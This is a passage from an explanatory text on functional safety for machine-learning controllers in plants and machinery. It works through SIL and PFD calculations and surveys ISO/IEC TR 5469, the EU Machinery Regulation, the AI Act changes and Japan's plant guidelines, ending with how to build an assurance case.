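| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Suppose that a tank's ordinary controller would overfill it once every 10 years, and the owner will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. A separate shutdown system has to stop all but one in 500 of these events, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) can be at most

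$$\text{PFD} = \frac{1/5000}{1/10} = 0.002,$$

which is in the SIL 2 range.

Meeting the target depends partly on regular testing. If hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate $\lambda$ and the system is tested at intervals of $T$, a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about $\lambda T/2$. A shutdown system that develops such a fault once in 250 years has a PFD of $0.004 \times 1/2 = 0.002$ with yearly tests. Testing every two years doubles the PFD to 0.004, which misses the target.

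The calculation also shows how a learned controller outside the safety system can affect safety. If it overfills the tank once a year instead of once a decade, the shutdown system needs a PFD of 0.0002, which is SIL 3. Under IEC 61511, designers can't assume that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than $10^{-5}$ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. They may need to assume a higher rate for a new learned controller. Four years without a failure can't rule out a rate of one every 16 months, and at that rate the shutdown system would again need SIL 3.

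A shared sensor can invalidate the calculation. Suppose that 2% of the overfillings come from a false level reading that also prevents the shutdown system from detecting the high level. Those events alone cause an overflow every 500 years, ten times as often as the owner will tolerate, even if the shutdown system works perfectly in every other case.

### Why learned software fits badly

The PFD formula describes equipment that breaks at random. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the start, so the standards control them mainly through how people write and check the code. Engineers specify what the program must do, trace each requirement to part of the design, review the code and test it. IEC 61511 also encourages the use of restricted programming languages in which certain errors are difficult to make.

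A neural network has no line of code that corresponds to "close the inlet above 90%". Its behaviour is spread over thousands of numbers that nobody chose individually. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists the problems this creates for verification, including the lack of a specification written in advance, the difficulty of separating one behaviour from another, and limited test coverage. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

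As a model is trained on more data from ordinary operation, it may fit common cases better but fit poorly the rare, critical cases that a safety function exists to handle.

Testing can make up for some of this. To show with 95% confidence that a function's PFD is no more than 0.002, engineers need about $3/0.002 = 1{,}500$ realistic emergencies without a failure. The tank in the example has one emergency a decade, so nearly all the tests would have to run in a simulator. The result would depend on how well the simulator represents faulty sensors, delays and worn valves.

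### The standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report, so it gives advice without setting requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but other methods can make up for the shortfall. No known set of methods is enough for Class III.

The report also grades how AI is used. The examples below are illustrative.

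| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system and able to act by itself | A network that shuts down a reactor |
| A2 | Part of a safety system but unable to act by itself | A diagnostic aid for a shutdown valve |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety system | A tool that writes or tests its program |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A controller that changes how often shutdowns are needed |
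| D | Separated so that it can't affect the safety function | A maintenance forecast made from exported data |

Under this grading, AI outside the safety system can still need a safety assessment. The controller that overfills the tank once a year is at level C and changes the required integrity level.

For AI that can't directly meet existing standards, the report proposes dividing the work into acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and human knowledge, and running the model. Engineers set acceptance criteria for each stage. Old readings could become a problem at the first stage, if the training set contains no delays, or at the last, if the plant's network is slow. The report's suggested architectures include a supervisor that keeps the AI within limits and a switch to another controller, much like Simplex.

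ISO and IEC are turning this advice into a technical specification, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes it hard for industry to adopt AI. Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI used to develop safety functions. DIN, the German standards body, began work on Part 1 on 26 February 2025, according to its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The latest stage listed for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, is the close of comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026. Drafts at that stage are likely to change.

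### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part, and their safety components. This clearly includes conveyors and robot cells. A distillation column consists mostly of vessels and pipes, so other safety laws may matter more for it.

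The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". When a manufacturer builds such systems into a machine, the requirement covers only those systems. A manufacturer that buys an already assessed component does not need a second assessment merely to install it. In the preamble, the European Union bases the stricter treatment on the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

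It isn't clear from the wording whether "self-evolving" covers frozen neural networks, the many that stop learning before they leave the factory. The preamble exempts software that can't learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that frozen networks count because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek has an interest in that reading because it sells assessments, but the preamble's concerns about data dependence and opacity do apply to frozen networks. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that they are not covered.

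The European Commission's guide to the regulation could clarify this, although it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission released four approved chapters in November 2026, but its editorial group had not yet agreed on the chapter on AI safety functions. Manufacturers that use frozen networks in safety functions would be wise to prepare for an outside assessment.

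The regulation also requires that, in any control system, hardware faults and logic errors must not create hazards, and neither operators nor the machine itself may change settings in a way that creates one, even during a learning phase. An autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. Such records would help investigators most if they included the age of each input, which the regulation doesn't explicitly require.

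It has no specific rule on stale data, but its closest requirement is that neither losing nor restoring a network connection may create a hazard. Restoring a connection can be more dangerous than losing it. If a gateway stores commands during an outage and releases them afterwards, a conveyor could receive a restart command that is several minutes old. A manufacturer must prevent that, but can choose whether to use an expiry time, check versions or discard the queue.

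Someone who retrains a machine's model, or otherwise changes its software, may legally count as its manufacturer if the original manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates enough new risk to require further protective measures. They must then carry out a new conformity assessment. A manufacturer that expects its model to change after sale must include the expected changes in the original risk assessment.

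### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

Machines with AI safety components were due to come under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its general law on AI, the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so the Act's detailed technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

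KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes that this amendment came at short notice and was long contentious. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, predicts that manufacturers will avoid two separate assessments, but says the effect on safety will depend on what the Commission writes.

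For at least part of the 18 months after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without the additional AI requirements, but its own rules on control systems and outside assessment will apply throughout. Manufacturers may use official standards written for the AI Act to show compliance until equivalent machinery standards exist.

The 2026 law also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only for automation or better performance doesn't qualify on that basis. However, the definition of a safety component still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A learned controller that saves energy may therefore have no safety function but still be a safety component if a wrong command could injure someone.

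The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their surroundings. When the Commission adapts this requirement for machinery, it could require manufacturers to state how old each input may be and to test what happens when an input stops updating. That would close much of the gap without imposing the same age limit on every machine.

### Japan's plant guidelines

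Japan's industry ministry, labour ministry and fire agency published *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* in November 2020, with a second edition in March 2021. The guidelines cover uses such as predicting pipe wall thickness, detecting early signs of abnormal operation and optimising processes.

Assessors first establish what the plant needs, then set measurable targets for the machine-learning component and check the data, model and software behind it. For example, a plant that uses a model to estimate pipe-wall thickness needs to avoid leaks, so the target might limit how often the model overestimates the remaining thickness. Assessors would then check whether the training data included enough badly corroded pipes. How strict the target must be depends on the possible harm and on whether people or other safeguards can prevent it.

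This approach gives a plant owner more specific guidance than the agencies' broad principles. For a level controller, the plant's need could be that a frozen reading never causes an overflow. The target would be a maximum time to detect the freeze, and the checks would cover whether training and testing included frozen values. The guidelines predate the use of language models as planners, so they are less complete for assessing such planners.

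### Should AI be part of the safety function?

The argument for keeping AI out of safety systems is that engineers can inspect conventional safeguards, such as a level switch and a shutdown valve, test them every year and estimate how often they fail. If those safeguards are independent of the learned controller, its mistakes lead to lost production more often than to deaths. The agencies' advice on language models and the traditional separation between control and safety systems are both consistent with this view.

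Supporters of certification point out that fixed logic responds only to the conditions its designers wrote down. The worker crushed by the sugar-bag stacker in 1987 had cleared the light beam, so the machine started. A camera system that recognised people might have kept it stopped. EUROGIP gives human detection and collision avoidance as examples of AI that affects machine safety, and EU law provides a way to bring such systems to market.

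Fixed logic could have prevented that accident too, if the machine had restarted only after someone pressed a button outside the danger area. At Texas City, a simple calculation from the flows would have exposed the false level reading. When engineers understand a hazard well enough to write a rule, the rule is usually easier to verify than a neural network. The case for AI is stronger when nobody can write an adequate rule, as with recognising a partly hidden person in a camera image.

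A possible compromise is to let AI trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. For example, a plant could pair the tank's shutdown system, which has a PFD of 0.002, with a learned detector that misses 20% of emergencies.

| Arrangement | Chance that both fail to stop the overflow |
|---|---|
| Shutdown system alone | 0.002 |
| Either one can shut the plant down | 0.0004 |
| The detector replaces the shutdown system | 0.2 |
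| The detector can cancel shutdowns, and wrongly cancels 1% of real ones | About 0.012 |

The second row assumes that the two fail independently, so a shared level sensor would remove much of the benefit. In the last row, a detector meant only to prevent needless shutdowns reduces the protection from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

Extra shutdowns also create safety risks. A detector with one false alarm every 1,000 hours would stop the plant about nine times a year. Each stop leads to a restart, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart. The compromise also fails on equipment with no safe stopped state, such as an isolated microgrid.

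Much of the disagreement stems from what test data developers can collect. They can gather direct evidence about a camera system by photographing people in thousands of positions around a robot, but they can't collect data from thousands of real runaway reactions. For now, certification is more plausible for detecting people near machines than for replacing a reactor's shutdown system. Engineers should give a learned detector in a reactor no credit in the SIL calculation until they have evidence of its failure rate and independence.

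### What an assurance case would contain

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* calls for the evidence needed to make such an argument for vehicles. A plant could use the same method to connect its tests of sensors, networks and learned software, which otherwise end up in separate reports.

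Consider the reactor that must stay below 95 °C and can heat up by 0.5 °C per second. The claim might be that old or false temperature readings will not make it exceed the limit. Suppose readings are at most 5 seconds old, the controller takes up to 1 second to respond, and the cooling valve takes 4 seconds to act. The reactor can warm by 5 °C in those 10 seconds. With a possible thermometer error of 1 °C, full cooling must start when the reading reaches

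$$95 - 0.5\,(5 + 1 + 4) - 1 = 89\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

Each number needs evidence. If readings are 9 seconds old in a test under heavy network traffic, cooling must start at 87 °C, or the owner must improve the network.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| No reading in use is more than 5 seconds old | Ages measured from the sensor's own timestamp, including during network faults | A stored value that receives a new timestamp |
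| The controller detects frozen and missing values in time | Tests that freeze each input high, low and at its set point, during start-up as well as steady running | A value frozen at the set point that goes unnoticed |
| The thermometer's error stays within 1 °C | Calibration records and comparison with an independent instrument | A drift that affects both instruments |
| The fallback works without the suspect reading | Trials of the actual valves with that signal disconnected | A fallback that uses the same thermometer |
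| The tested software is the software in use | Version records and repeated tests after retraining | An update that nobody retested |

The last column is a safeguard against a known weakness of assurance cases, whose writers may look only for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. People could make the same assumption about a learned controller that has run for several years without incident.

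The case also has to be updated when the plant changes. Recalibrating the thermometer affects the 1 °C allowance, moving the software to a remote data centre affects the 5 seconds, and a worn valve may need more than 4 seconds. If the case lists which test to repeat after each change, a maintenance crew can tell when the 89 °C threshold is no longer valid.
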